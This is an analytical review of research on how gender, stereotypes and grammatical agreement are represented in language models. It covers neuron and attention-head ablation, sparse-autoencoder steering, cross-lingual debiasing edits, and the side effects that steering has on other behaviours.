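The result depends on what replaces the neurons' values. When Veloso and Schütze used each neuron's average value instead of zero, Llama's factual accuracy suffered much less, and the probability of the correct answer fell only to 88.2%. The stereotyped answer's share of the gendered answers was still 66%, so this version was more selective. In Olmo, using averages was far worse than zeroing and cut the probability of correct factual answers from 90.1% to 57.5%. An edit that works on one model may fail badly on another of similar size.

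Ablation also damaged the grammar of the English output. On prompts such as "The nurse is nice, isn't", where a pronoun has to come next, Veloso and Schütze counted the parts of speech among Olmo's ten likeliest next words. Zeroing just five neurons reduced personal pronouns from 308 to 130 and raised base-form verbs from 232 to 344. This shows that neurons chosen for a stereotype can also help keep a sentence grammatical, although the grammar affected here isn't gender agreement.

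Veloso and Schütze ablated only neurons that were important for stereotypes and not for factual gender, using 50 such neurons in Llama. The average probability of the stereotyped answer rose slightly, from 67.7% to 68.0%, and none of the model's preferred answers changed. The neurons that matter for the stereotype seem to be mostly the shared ones. But excluding the shared neurons probably also excluded the most influential ones, so a fairer test would compare exclusive and shared neurons with similar scores.

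### How a stereotype test would score the ablation

After the ablation, Llama preferred the stereotyped answer on 53% of GKnow's stereotype prompts, down from 79%. That would look like a success on a benchmark with only these prompts, but the share of factual prompts on which Llama preferred the correct answer also fell, from 100% to 90%. About half of the new errors were the wrong gender, and the rest were neutral answers.

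Zakizadeh, Eskandari Miandoab and Pilehvar (2023), in *DiFair*, designed a score to catch this. Their 2,506 English sentences come from Wikipedia and Reddit, and each has one gendered word missing. In 984 of them, another word settles the gender. In the other 1,522, nothing does. The score has two parts:

specific = average of |pₘ − p_f| on sentences with a cue

neutral = 1 − average of |pₘ − p_f| on sentences without one

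Here *pₘ* and *p_f* are the probabilities of the most likely masculine and feminine words. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the neutral and specific scores, so a model can't do well by avoiding gender altogether. Veloso and Schütze report only the gaps, but the scores can be calculated from them. After the ablation, Llama's neutral score rises from 93.5 to 97.8 out of 100, but its specific score falls from 45.6 to 15.3 and its overall score from 61 to 26. These figures come from only 112 DiFair sentences, those in which the missing word is the last one.

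Zakizadeh and colleagues had found the same trade-off in models that nobody had tried to debias. DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate the English model BERT, seemed much fairer than BERT on sentences without a gender cue. But on sentences with one, its top prediction was a gendered word of any kind only 58% of the time, compared with 80% for BERT. It looked neutral partly because it was worse at filling the blank. Debiasing methods also usually improved neutrality but reduced gender knowledge.

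DiFair's specific score uses the size of the gap but ignores its sign, so a model that was certain a queen is "he" would get a perfect score. Because the score measures confidence about gender rather than accuracy, GKnow's factual prompts are needed to check whether the answer is right.

Veloso and Schütze say that their findings apply only to English and that it is unclear how they extend to languages with grammatical gender.

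### Attention heads that read "he" and "she"

Manna and colleagues studied how a pronoun in an English sentence affects the gender of an occupation in its translation. They compared three models further trained for translation, TowerInstruct, GemmaX2 and TowerPlus, with the general models they were built from. The Spanish results show how this training changed Minimal Pair Accuracy (second column) and Prior Bias (third column).

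| Model | Both translations correct | Masculine with "they" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 16.4% | 85.6% |
| TowerInstruct (from Llama 2) | 43.6% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 2 | 20.4% | 87.4% |
| GemmaX2 (from Gemma 2) | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| TowerPlus (from Gemma 2) | 87.0% | 92.8% |

All three translation models used pronouns much better than their base models, but the masculine default remained strong in each and grew stronger in TowerPlus. The earlier Italian study by Manna and colleagues tested only the Llama 2 family and concluded that translation training reduces the default. With the second family included, better pronoun use does not always come with a weaker default.

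To find the heads responsible, Manna and colleagues recorded how much attention each head gave to "he" or "she" while the model wrote the occupation and its article. They ranked the heads separately for the two pronouns, using only sentence pairs that the model had translated correctly. Then they set the outputs of the top-ranked heads to zero, up to 20 at once, and compared the probabilities of the masculine and feminine articles, such as Spanish *el* and *la*. They left out German because some of its articles, such as *der*, are ambiguous.

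The table shows how often the model's preferred article switched to the wrong gender. It also splits the feminine cases into those that fit the stereotype, such as a female nurse, and those that contradict it, such as a female mechanic.

| Model | Language | Heads zeroed | Feminine to masculine | Fits stereotype | Contradicts stereotype | Masculine to feminine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TowerInstruct | Italian | 4 (0.4%) | 74.3% | 69.3% | 78.5% | 9.5% |
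| | French | 5 (0.5%) | 79.1% | 74.2% | 83.3% | 4.3% |
| | Spanish | 6 (0.6%) | 74.7% | 66.2% | 82.1% | 6.2% |
| GemmaX2 | Italian | 12 (1.8%) | 49.6% | 31.3% | 69.8% | 8.2% |
| | French | 17 (2.5%) | 51.9% | 24.4% | 71.4% | 8.1% |
| | Spanish | 17 (2.5%) | 51.1% | 27.5% | 66.6% | 5.0% |
| TowerPlus | Italian | 7 (1.0%) | 27.2% | 28.8% | 26.1% | 0.6% |
| | French | 16 (2.4%) | 27.8% | 24.4% | 29.8% | 1.4% |
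| | Spanish | 15 (2.2%) | 19.2% | 20.1% | 18.7% | 0.6% |

Zeroing up to 20 random heads left the probabilities largely unchanged, so the chosen heads help carry the pronoun's gender to the article. In TowerInstruct, as few as four of them determine the article's gender in most feminine cases.

### Correcting a masculine default

Manna and colleagues interpret the asymmetry as a correction mechanism. On this view, the model defaults to the masculine, and these heads override that default when the pronoun is "she". Without them, the model uses the masculine even for "she". Sentences with "he" hardly change because the default is already correct. The French LSTMs described earlier showed a similar asymmetry when Sukumaran and colleagues ablated single units.

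However, the flip rates don't show that the heads respond more strongly to "she" than to "he", because a masculine default could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model has a default of −2, on a scale where positive totals produce a feminine article. "She" adds 3 and "he" subtracts 3, so the totals are +1 and −5. Removing the pronoun's contribution leaves −2 in each case, so only the feminine article flips, even though the heads responded equally strongly to both pronouns. Average attention to "she" was higher than to "he" in every model and language tested, which is better evidence of a real difference, although attention alone doesn't establish an effect on the output.

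With the heads removed and the pronoun's influence reduced, GemmaX2 relied more on the occupation to choose gender in its Spanish translations. Only 27.5% of the feminine cases that fit the stereotype became masculine, compared with 66.6% of those that contradicted it. A masculine default alone can't explain this difference, because it would make a female nurse masculine as often as a female mechanic. The masculine cases show the same pattern. None of those that fit the stereotype became feminine, but 12.6% of those that contradicted it did, as when a male nurse becomes *la enfermera*.

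In GemmaX2, much of the stereotype seems to bypass the heads that carry the pronoun's gender. TowerInstruct shows a smaller difference of the same kind, and TowerPlus shows almost none for feminine forms. If a model handles stereotype and factual gender separately, an edit may be able to weaken the stereotype and keep the factual gender. Ablating these heads makes translations more masculine and, in GemmaX2, more stereotyped, so an edit aimed at the stereotype of "nurse" should leave them intact.

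This doesn't contradict GKnow. Attention heads bring information from "she" or "nurse" to the position where the model produces its answer, while many of the neurons that Veloso and Schütze ablated help produce that answer. Stereotypes and factual gender could therefore pass through different heads and still reach the same neurons, which would make "she" more likely in both cases. No one has tested both stages in one model, and the two studies also differ in language, task and training.

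Manna and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They chose heads by direct attention to the pronoun, so they would miss information that passes through other words or heads first. TowerPlus probably has such indirect routes, since it kept most of its feminine articles despite having the strongest masculine default. Masculine gender could also depend on a separate or more widely distributed mechanism. The three languages in the ablation are closely related, and they didn't try to reduce bias in the study.

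The ablation results also cover only the article. Manna and colleagues justify this by the near-perfect agreement between articles and nouns mentioned earlier, but they measured that agreement in intact models. Even there, feminine agreement was slightly less reliable in some cases, such as TowerInstruct's Italian, where it was 94.8%, against 99.9% for masculine forms. After an ablation, a model that has written *el* may continue correctly with *el mecánico cansado*, "the tired mechanic", or it may use the pronoun again later and write *el mecánico cansada*. Letting the ablated models finish their translations would show which happens. Adding sentences about suitcases and tables would test whether the heads matter for inanimate nouns.

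### Can better-chosen neurons be more precise?

You, Nikeghbal and Diesner (2026), in *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models*, report much more precise control of gender in English. They worked with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and looked for neurons that respond to only one of three kinds of sentence: feminine, masculine or neutral. One part of their selection score is the standardised difference in a neuron's average activation:

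d = (μ_g − μ_rest) / √((σ²_g + σ²_rest) / 2)

Here μ_g and σ²_g are the mean and variance of the neuron's activation on sentences of one gender, and μ_rest and σ²_rest are those for the other two kinds of sentences combined. The other parts of the score compare how often the neuron is active and the relative size of its average activation. For example, a neuron joins the feminine set only if its combined score is highest for feminine sentences and it passes fixed thresholds.

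You and colleagues then switched off the neurons for two genders and asked each model to rewrite sentences in the third. When Llama was asked for feminine sentences, feminine words rose from 7.6% to 8.4% of its output on the larger of two datasets, and masculine words fell from 2.6% to 2.3%. Two earlier ways of choosing neurons reduced the share of feminine words in the same test. Two human judges also accepted the gender of more rewritten sentences with the intervention than without it. The share rose from 85% to 99% for one judge and from 87% to 94% for the other.

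The evidence for precision is weaker than these results suggest. All the changes in word shares were below one percentage point, and You and colleagues report no comparison with random neurons. For Qwen on the smaller dataset, the share of feminine words rose by 0.07 points with the chosen thresholds, but other thresholds gave changes between −0.22 and +0.08. The paper also reports some changes with the wrong sign. When Llama's target was masculine, it reports that feminine words fell by 0.65 points, but its detailed figures show a rise from 0.89% to 1.54%, which is the kind of leakage into the wrong gender that the method is supposed to prevent.

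Some rewrites changed more than they should have. When asked for a feminine version of a sentence about a fireman who carried a child ("him") to safety, the model also turned the child into a girl. In another example, it changed a chairwoman to "the man", which dropped her position from the sentence.

The neurons differ from those in GKnow. You et al. selected neurons by how they respond to text, and 47% of those in Llama and 78% of those in Qwen were in the first six layers. Veloso and Schütze selected neurons by their effect on the answer, and the examples they describe are mostly near the end of the model. Neurons that recognise words like "policewoman" may well be more specific than neurons that help write "she". But specific neurons may also have little influence on the output. In both studies, neurons chosen because they belonged to only one category had small effects.

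The tests differ even more than the neurons. The prompt in You et al. specifies which gender to write in, so the model doesn't have to infer one from "nurse" or "queen". The masculine version of a sentence about a queen should be about a king, so the factual gender is supposed to change. The test can show whether an intervention separates feminine from masculine and neutral wording, but not whether it separates a stereotype from a fact. One of the two datasets also mixes stereotype with fact, because the model that made its neutral sentences replaced stereotyped adjectives along with gendered nouns, for example changing "daring boy" to "adventurous child".

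So the difference in tests is enough to explain why one study found precise control and the other found entanglement. Running GKnow's prompts with You and colleagues' feminine neurons switched off would show whether their selection method also helps separate stereotype from factual gender. If "she" became less likely after "the nurse" but not after "the sister", their method would have found neurons that Veloso and Schütze's method missed.

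## Can steering one feature change gender and nothing else, in every language?

One neuron can respond to several unrelated things, which makes neurons hard to edit with precision. In one small language model, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A sparse autoencoder describes the neurons' activations using many more features than there are neurons, with only a few features active at a time. If one of those features represented only gender, a researcher could turn it up or down without side effects.

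Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, steered features for grammatical concepts, including gender, in Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B. They found a feature that matters for gender in 15 languages and report that steering one concept rarely disturbed the others. But they didn't test stereotypes, and their measure can't detect broken grammatical agreement.

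### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder learns to rewrite an activation *x* as a sum of features:

x = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + ε(x)

Each vᵢ is a direction of length 1, and fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature *i* in this activation. The vector *b* is constant, and ε(x) is the part the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the total strength of the features, so most of them are zero for any given word. The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of active features. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore used a "gated" version, which calculates separately whether a feature is active and how strong it is.

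They trained their autoencoders on the models' middle layer, using 250 million tokens of mostly English text. Each autoencoder has eight features for every dimension of the activation, about 33,000 in all. English doesn't mark tables and books for gender, so training on it does little to encourage a feature for grammatical gender, and the gender features the autoencoders learn may mostly concern people.

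One check makes a large gap of this kind less likely. Brinkmann and colleagues replaced Llama's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and measured how much of the layer's contribution to prediction remained. This was 92.6% in English, 92.9% in French, 90.3% in German and 85.2% in Turkish. But gender agreement affects only some words in a French sentence, so a missing gender feature might barely lower these averages. Also, none of the nine languages checked is Slavic or Semitic.

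### A gender feature in 15 languages

To find grammatical features, Brinkmann and colleagues used annotated sentences in 23 languages, including five Romance languages, four Slavic languages, Arabic and Hebrew. For each language and concept, they added up the activations of all the tokens in each sentence and trained a linear classifier on these sums to detect the concept. They then used gradients, much as Veloso and Schütze did for neurons, to estimate how much each feature contributed to the classifier's output, and kept the 32 most influential.

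The overlap between languages reached 50% for some concepts. Feature 22860 was among the most influential features in all 15 languages that inflect for gender. These must include the 11 Romance, Slavic and Semitic languages.

A noun's meaning can't fully explain such a feature, because many nouns, such as "bridge", differ in gender between languages. Perhaps the model computes a noun's gender separately in each language and then activates the same feature. Or the feature may respond mainly to mentions of men and women, whose gender stays the same in translation. In that case, the classifiers may rely on it because many sentences mention people. The published results fit both explanations.

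The classifiers depended mostly on the shared features. When Brinkmann and colleagues ablated every feature that was influential in at least two languages, the average accuracy of Llama's classifiers fell to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64%. These averages cover all the concepts, not just gender.

On their project page, Brinkmann and colleagues describe this result as a drop in the model's own ability to predict grammatical properties such as subject–verb agreement. But the experiment measured the effect on the classifiers, not on the words the model chose. The paper mentions features that strongly affected a classifier but had no similar effect on the model's text. So the importance of feature 22860 to 15 classifiers doesn't show that the model uses it to choose between *la* and *el*.

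Different concepts also shared features. Masculine and singular shared 40.6% of their multilingual features, compared with an average of 13.9% for all pairs of concepts. Lists drawn at random from 33,000 features would share almost none. Brinkmann and colleagues attribute the overlap to the many words that mark gender and number together. For example, French *il* ("he") is both masculine and singular, and changing either property changes the word.

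Turning down one of these shared features to make a model's output less masculine could therefore also make the model use fewer singular forms. Similarly, grammatical gender and stereotype may share features in Spanish. *Enfermera* is grammatically feminine and names a stereotypically female job, so a feature that responds to the word could represent both the gender and the stereotype.

### Steering a translation

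To steer the model, Brinkmann and colleagues set one feature to a chosen value *c* and left the others, and the error term, as they were. In terms of the formula above, this changes the activation to

x' = x + (c − f_k(x)) v_k

where *k* is the chosen feature. Suppose the value is 10. An activation in which the feature is at 0 moves by 10 along v_k, and one in which it is already at 4 moves by 6, so both end at 10. Unlike adding a fixed amount, this removes the differences between words, and setting *c* to zero ablates the feature.

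Brinkmann and colleagues picked one feature per concept by looking at the words that activated it. They recorded each feature's highest value over 20 million tokens of text, tried several multiples of that value and kept the one that worked best. They changed only the activation at the latest position as the model wrote a translation.

In one example from Brinkmann and colleagues, activating a single feminine feature changed several words consistently during translation from English into German. In the English sentence, Singapore's deputy prime minister, Wong Kan Seng, greets a man ("he"), who then talks with the prime minister, Lee Hsien Loong. With the feature activated, *er* ("he") became *sie* ("she"), both politicians' titles took the feminine form *Premierministerin*, and *dem* became the matching feminine article *der*.

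The German is grammatical, but the translation is wrong. The English sentence uses "he", and both politicians are men, so the feature overrode factual gender. The example is also an easy test of agreement. The adjectives for "deputy" and "Singaporean" have the same ending in the masculine and feminine here, and no article or adjective in the sentence agrees with a noun for a thing. The example therefore doesn't show whether the same steering would turn *der alte Tisch*, "the old table", into the ungrammatical *die alte Tisch*.

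A Spanish example involving number gives better evidence about agreement in a Romance language. The sentence says that few people consider certain animals dinosaurs, because they have wings and can fly. With a singular feature active, *los consideran* became *lo consideran*, *tienen* ("have") became *tiene*, and *pueden* ("can") became *puede*. *Pocos* ("few") correctly stayed plural, because it refers to the people, not the animals. This suggests that steering a grammatical feature need not change every word that could carry the property. However, this is one chosen example, and number has no comparable stereotype to separate from the grammar.

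Other attempts failed, either leaving the translation unchanged or producing nonsense, such as the same token repeated endlessly. Steering usually needed values well above any that the feature reaches in normal text, and with such large pushes, even a small overlap between the gender feature's direction and another direction matters. Suppose the gender feature's direction has a cosine of 0.1 with the direction for grammatical number. A push of 2 along the gender direction also moves the activation by 0.2 along the number direction, but a push of 20 moves it by 2.

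The right strength also varied with the concept and the language, according to Brinkmann and colleagues, so a setting that works in French may fail in German even if both languages use the feature. They cite evidence that simpler methods give finer control, such as adding the difference between the average activations of two groups of sentences. The features may also be unstable. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* cites findings that autoencoders learn different features when retrained, so a second autoencoder for Llama might have no close match for feature 22860. It also cites findings that autoencoders yield features that look interpretable even in untrained models.

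### What the selectivity score counts

Brinkmann and colleagues scored steering in two ways, using the classifiers they had already trained. For each setting, they translated 64 sentences with and without steering and let the classifiers read both versions. Efficacy is the share of sentences for which the classifier for the steered concept changed its answer. Selectivity looks at the classifiers for all the other concepts:

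selectivity = translations in which no other classifier changed its answer / all translations

The researchers tested gender in English, French and German, and number and tense in Turkish, which has no grammatical gender. They describe interference between concepts as "generally very rare". Efficacy was less consistent. Steering one feature was often enough to change a concept, but for some concepts it often wasn't. Efficacy and selectivity need to be read together, because steering that changes nothing causes no interference and so has a selectivity of 100%.

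Even together, the scores can miss serious errors. The table shows four possible results of steering *Il a peint le vieux mur*, "he painted the old wall", towards the feminine, assuming that the classifiers correctly detect feminine words and plural words.

| French translation after steering | Counts as effective | Counts as selective | Grammatical |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Il a peint le vieux mur* (no change) | no | yes | yes |
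| *Elle a peint le vieux mur* ("she") | yes | yes | yes |
| *Il a peint la vieille mur* (wrong gender for "wall") | yes | yes | no |
| *Elle a peint les vieux murs* ("she", "walls") | yes | no | yes |

The third translation breaks gender agreement but gets full marks on both scores. *Mur* is masculine, so *la vieille* is wrong, but the gender classifier only has to detect that the sentence now contains feminine words. It isn't designed to check whether those words belong together, because its input is the sum of all the activations in the sentence. None of the other classifiers tests agreement either.

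The scores also don't measure stereotyping, because no classifier detects it. In Brinkmann and colleagues' published examples, the English, French and German sentences that test gender use names that lead to a pronoun. For example, "When Sarah was at the park" continues with "she". Occupations, including the French for "doctor" and the Turkish for "nurse", appear only in the sentences that test number. High selectivity therefore means that changing a person's gender rarely changed number, tense or another grammatical concept. It doesn't show how the feature affects "nurse" when no cue indicates the person's gender.

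The steered feature could carry grammatical gender, factual gender or both. The German example shows that steering it can change the gender of people, but a feature carrying either kind of gender would do that. Checking which words activate the feature would help to distinguish these possibilities. If it is active on Spanish *mesa*, "table", it carries grammatical gender. If it is active on English "queen", it carries factual gender. If it is also active on English "nurse" in a sentence with no gender cue, it carries a stereotype too, since "nurse" has no grammatical gender to explain the activation.

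### Do languages share a gender signal?

If languages share a feature, editing it in one language would likely affect others. That would help remove a stereotype from many languages at once, but any damage to grammar could also spread.

Schröter and Basirat (2025), in *Universal Patterns of Grammatical Gender in Multilingual Large Language Models*, studied how far information about grammatical gender carries over between language families in mBERT, a multilingual version of BERT. They measured usable information, which is how much a given kind of predictor can learn about gender from the model's vectors. They conclude that gender relies on abstract features of meaning that languages largely share, and that the information is easier to extract from the higher layers.

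Meaning determines gender mainly for nouns that denote people, so the shared part may consist largely of factual gender, while the gender of objects may depend more on information specific to each language. If so, editing the shared part would affect *reina* ("queen") and *enfermera* across languages, putting factual gender at risk in all of them, but might not affect *mesa* or agreement with other nouns for things. The evidence is indirect, because a predictor may find information that the model doesn't use.

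The swaps between "Mary" and "James" described earlier are more direct evidence, since they change the model's predictions. *Causal Interventions* (August 2026) covers 15 languages, though not every test includes all of them. For each language, the method learned a gender direction in 100 training steps of four examples each. The researchers then tested it on 100 new sentence pairs, both in that language and in others. The transfer between languages mentioned earlier was significantly better than in a control with unrelated answer words.

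Transfer worked better between languages with similar syntax, whether the swap took place at the name, the verb or the word "because". The four models had 1 to 3.4 billion parameters, and size alone made no significant difference. But when the swap took place at the verb, similarity between languages mattered more in larger models. If this trend continues, edits to larger models may carry over less well from Spanish to Russian than from Spanish to Italian.

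These directions may be specific to the pronouns "he" and "she" and their translations. For number, the researchers could check this with new answer words, but for gender they found none that worked across languages. They argue against a purely word-based explanation partly on the grounds that transfer follows syntactic similarity. But languages with similar syntax are often related and share vocabulary, so this is weaker evidence than a test with new answer words would have been. A further complication in the Russian sentences is that a past-tense verb before the pronoun can already show the person's gender, and this verb keeps its old ending when the researchers swap the reading at the name.

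In the translation models that Manna and colleagues studied, the attention heads that attended most to the English pronoun were also largely the same for Italian, Spanish, French and German. Editing those heads for Spanish would therefore probably affect Italian too, though not necessarily equally. In GemmaX2, the largest drop in correct feminine articles came after ablating seven heads for Italian and French, but twelve for Spanish.

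The heads may be shared across target languages because every translation starts from English. A head that finds "she" in an English sentence is useful whatever the target language. The heads could therefore be the same even if the model had separate ways of producing *la* and *die*. Translating from several source languages into Spanish would help distinguish these possibilities.

### German prompts and Czech stereotypes

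Limisiewicz and colleagues ask whether languages share an encoding of gender bias, citing *Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models* (2022) by Gonen, Ravfogel and Goldberg on the question. To test whether edits transfer between languages, they fitted 2DAMA, their method for erasing stereotypes while protecting factual gender, to prompts in one language and measured bias in translations into others. They used no Russian prompts for any edit, so any change in Russian comes from transfer.

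The table gives the results on WinoMT. ΔS is the stereotype gap, and ΔG is the advantage of men over women.

| Prompts used for the edit | German ΔS | German ΔG | Czech ΔS | Czech ΔG | Russian ΔS | Russian ΔG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 30.5 | 3.7 | 26.3 | 2.1 | 10.2 | 25.7 |
| English | 28.5 | 11.1 | 21.2 | 7.9 | 7.0 | 31.4 |
| German | 14.4 | 3.3 | 15.1 | 21.6 | 4.0 | 31.3 |
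| Czech | 24.3 | 6.2 | 17.2 | 14.6 | 3.9 | 32.0 |
| All three | 24.0 | 8.1 | 18.7 | 23.2 | 1.3 | 33.4 |

German prompts reduced the stereotype gap by 61% in Russian and 43% in Czech, where they worked better than Czech prompts. Neither language has articles, so the edit evidently affects more than the German articles *der* and *die*. English prompts had the weakest effect on the gap in all three languages, even though the sentences to be translated were in English. An edit fitted to the choice between "he" and "she" may miss much of what determines a German or Czech noun's form.

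Limisiewicz and colleagues see the results as evidence that debiasing transfers between languages, but the male advantage (ΔG) grew. With German prompts, it rose from 2.1 to 21.6 in Czech and from 25.7 to 31.3 in Russian. Using all the prompts together gave Russian its smallest stereotype gap and its largest male advantage.

A shift towards masculine forms could explain this pattern, as it could 2DAMA's Czech results. This could happen if the languages share a gender signal and the edit weakens it in all of them. In the French LSTMs described earlier, feminine agreement suffered most when researchers removed units that carried gender. If Czech and Russian forms depend on the signal in the same way, weakening it would make the model use more masculine nouns for women, in both stereotypically male and stereotypically female jobs. The effect that carries over from German may then come partly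 from damage to the gender signal rather than from removing a stereotype.

The German results fit this explanation less well, since German prompts reduced the German stereotype gap without raising ΔG. Some real debiasing may therefore transfer to Czech and Russian along with the masculine shift. Accuracy figures for women and men in each occupation would show how much of the change comes from debiasing and how much from the shift.

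Limisiewicz and colleagues recommend using prompts in the target language to control the male advantage, but their figures support this only for German. In Czech, English prompts raised ΔG to 7.9, while Czech prompts raised it to 14.6. There were no Russian prompts to compare.

Some of the ΔS figures are also uncertain. Besides the German mismatch noted earlier (14.4 here, 22.6 in the main results), the paper gives both 17.2 and 18.0 for Czech with Czech prompts, and the preprint has the same mismatches. For Czech, German prompts still look better than Czech ones whichever figure is right. The German mismatch matters more. If 14.4 is right, German prompts halve the stereotype gap for German, and adding prompts in other languages undoes much of that gain. If 22.6 is right, German prompts reduce the gap by only a quarter and do about as well as all the prompts together.

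### Steering a stereotype feature

No study found so far steers or ablates a stereotype feature in a Romance, Slavic or Semitic language and then measures grammatical agreement. Of the closest studies, only Limisiewicz and colleagues' targeted stereotypes, and it didn't measure agreement.

Existing tools would be enough for such a study in Spanish. An autoencoder trained on Spanish text would be more likely to learn the gender of nouns for things than one trained mostly on English. Researchers could then look for features that respond to "nurse" in English sentences with no gender cue, but not to "queen" or to *mesa* ("table"). They could ablate any they found only at the occupation word while the model translates into Spanish, so that the pronoun's activation stays the same. The four-part test would show whether "nurse" still favours *enfermera*, and whether "she", *reina* and *maleta* ("suitcase")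 still get the right forms.

If every feature that responds to "nurse" also responds to "queen", that would be evidence of entanglement, but only at that layer and with that autoencoder. Repeating the search with a second autoencoder would show whether the overlap comes from the language model or from how the first autoencoder divided the model's activations.

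## What does the gender case show about edits to other behaviours?

Researchers also steer models to flatter users less, answer more briefly or sound more cautious. These edits have side effects too, but it is often unclear which ones count as damage. An edit that reduces sycophancy (agreeing with users regardless of the facts) may also make a model less warm, and people disagree about how warm a model should be. Spanish gender agreement is easier to judge because it has right answers regardless of anyone's social views. *La mesa vieja*, "the old table", is right and *la mesa viejo* is wrong. Researchers can therefore count errors before and after an edit, in a property very close to the stereotype.

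Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, had no such standard. They measured how steering each of about 50 behaviours changed 67 behaviours in all, and used a separate language model to score every answer. Steering one model towards thoroughness also made it disclose more uncertainty, which may be a side effect or just part of being thorough. The scores are also uncertain. One author rated answers without seeing the scores, by correcting ratings that a language model had drafted. These ratings agreed with the scores well enough to meet the study's criterion on only 4 of 15 behaviours.

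### Steering against social bias

In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) built steering vectors for eight kinds of social bias in Mistral 7B Instruct. For each vector, they used 300 pairs of prompts from BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social groups. The prompts in each pair differed only in whether the answer was more or less stereotyped, and the researchers found the main direction in which the activations differed. The table gives the gender results, along with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Higher is better in every column.

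| Method | BBQ | CLEAR-Bias | StereoSet | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0 | 61.9 | 58.2 | 50.7 |
| Prompt asking for fair answers | 56.3 | 76.7 | 54.8 | 34.4 |
| Self-Debias (the model checks its own answers) | 55.2 | 63.3 | not applicable | 41.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 59.5 | 63.3 | 72.6 | 27.3 |
| Steering | 67.0 | 77.6 | 62.5 | 46.8 |

Averaged over all the kinds of bias tested, steering improved scores by 12.8 points on BBQ, 8.3 on CLEAR-Bias and 1 on StereoSet. It lowered MMLU scores by 3.9 points, compared with 23.4 for fine-tuning. But the fine-tuned model is a weak comparison, because it scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU's four-option questions.

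The BBQ gain could hide damage to the model's ability to use the facts it is given. Half of BBQ's questions don't contain enough information to answer, and the right response is that nobody can tell. The other half do contain the answer, much as "she" settles the gender of a nurse. Siddique and colleagues report one accuracy figure for each kind of bias, and for gender it rose from 53% to 67% with steering. That rise could occur even if steering only made the model decline to answer more often. With an invented split, for example, accuracy could rise from 40% to 90% on the unanswerable questions while falling from 66% to 44% on the answerable ones.

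MMLU wouldn't reveal this, because its questions test other knowledge. It also wouldn't show whether a steered model still wrote *la mesa vieja*. Siddique and colleagues acknowledge that MMLU may miss some aspects of language understanding. In English, GKnow exposed such damage only because it scored factual gender separately from stereotype.

### A gender vector without labels

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs*, found gender directions without labelled examples. Their preprint, *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, describes tests on eight models. The method asks a model which gender a sentence describes and records a score:

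s = P(female words) − P(male words)

It then averages the activations for sentences with clearly positive scores and for those with clearly negative ones, giving more weight to larger scores and measuring both averages from the activations of neutral sentences. The difference between the two averages gives the direction *v*. To steer, the method changes each activation in proportion to its reading along *v*:

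x' = x + λ(x·v)v

With λ = −1 this is ablation, applied at one layer. With λ = −2 it reverses the sign of the reading.

Because the change is proportional to the reading, sentences with little gender signal stay almost the same. The bias score, the square root of the average of s², fell from 0.65 to 0.02 in Mistral-Nemo-12B and from 0.65 to 0.32 in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen-1.8B, the edit also made the model give "nurse" or "doctor" as the person's job at more similar rates for men's and women's names. The published version reports that the method also works for racial bias.

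However, the bias score counts factual gender as bias. Cyberey and colleagues replaced gendered words with neutral ones in only half of their sentences, so many of the others still state the person's gender. A model that answers those correctly should score close to 1 or −1 on them. If even a tenth of the sentences had kept such scores, the overall figure would be at least 0.32. Mistral-Nemo's figure is 0.02, so it must have almost entirely stopped favouring the correct gender, even where the sentence states it. The edit leaves sentences with weak gender signals alone and changes "queen" at least as much as "nurse". The preprint reports no separate test of gender cues or of general ability.

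### How far side effects spread

Ong and colleagues measured the side effects of steering in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They steered each behaviour at five strengths on 96 prompts and fitted a line to each of the 67 scores. They calculated the effect of one behaviour on another by multiplying the line's slope by the range of strengths. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant effect, so steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, while steering in random directions, as a control, changed scores by about 0.007 points.

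The effects often differed by direction. Steering towards thoroughness increased the disclosure of uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty reduced thoroughness. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs. Edits to gender could also have different effects in each direction. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan removed grammatical gender from word vectors and found that stereotypes remained, but that doesn't show that removing a stereotype would leave grammatical gender intact.

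Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, used existing benchmarks instead of one set of prompts. They tested five steering methods on three models and 18 datasets, and summarised the side effects as

√(average of (score after − score before)²)

over the datasets that the edit did not target. This average can make a serious failure look mild. If one of 16 datasets falls by 20 points and the rest stay the same, the result is 5.

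Reasoning scores moved by less than 2% on this measure. Social behaviours such as sycophancy, and judgments about morality and politics, moved by about 5% in two models and more than 10% in Llama-3.1-8B. Steering against bias closed less than 20% of the gap to a perfect score, yet it changed how often two of the models made things up. Steering against made-up answers shifted political views, from 25% to the right in one model to 28% to the left in another. So an edit can change other behaviours while barely affecting reasoning scores.

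Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), an early test of sparse-autoencoder features, found similar effects in Claude 3 Sonnet. One of the 29 features tested responded to discussions of gender bias. Raising its steering factor from −5 to 5, a range in which steering did little harm to the model's general knowledge, increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%, even though the feature doesn't necessarily respond to text about age. Two other features, for neutrality and for multiple perspectives, reduced bias in all nine categories tested. The measurements are noisy because they rest on ten sampled answers per question.

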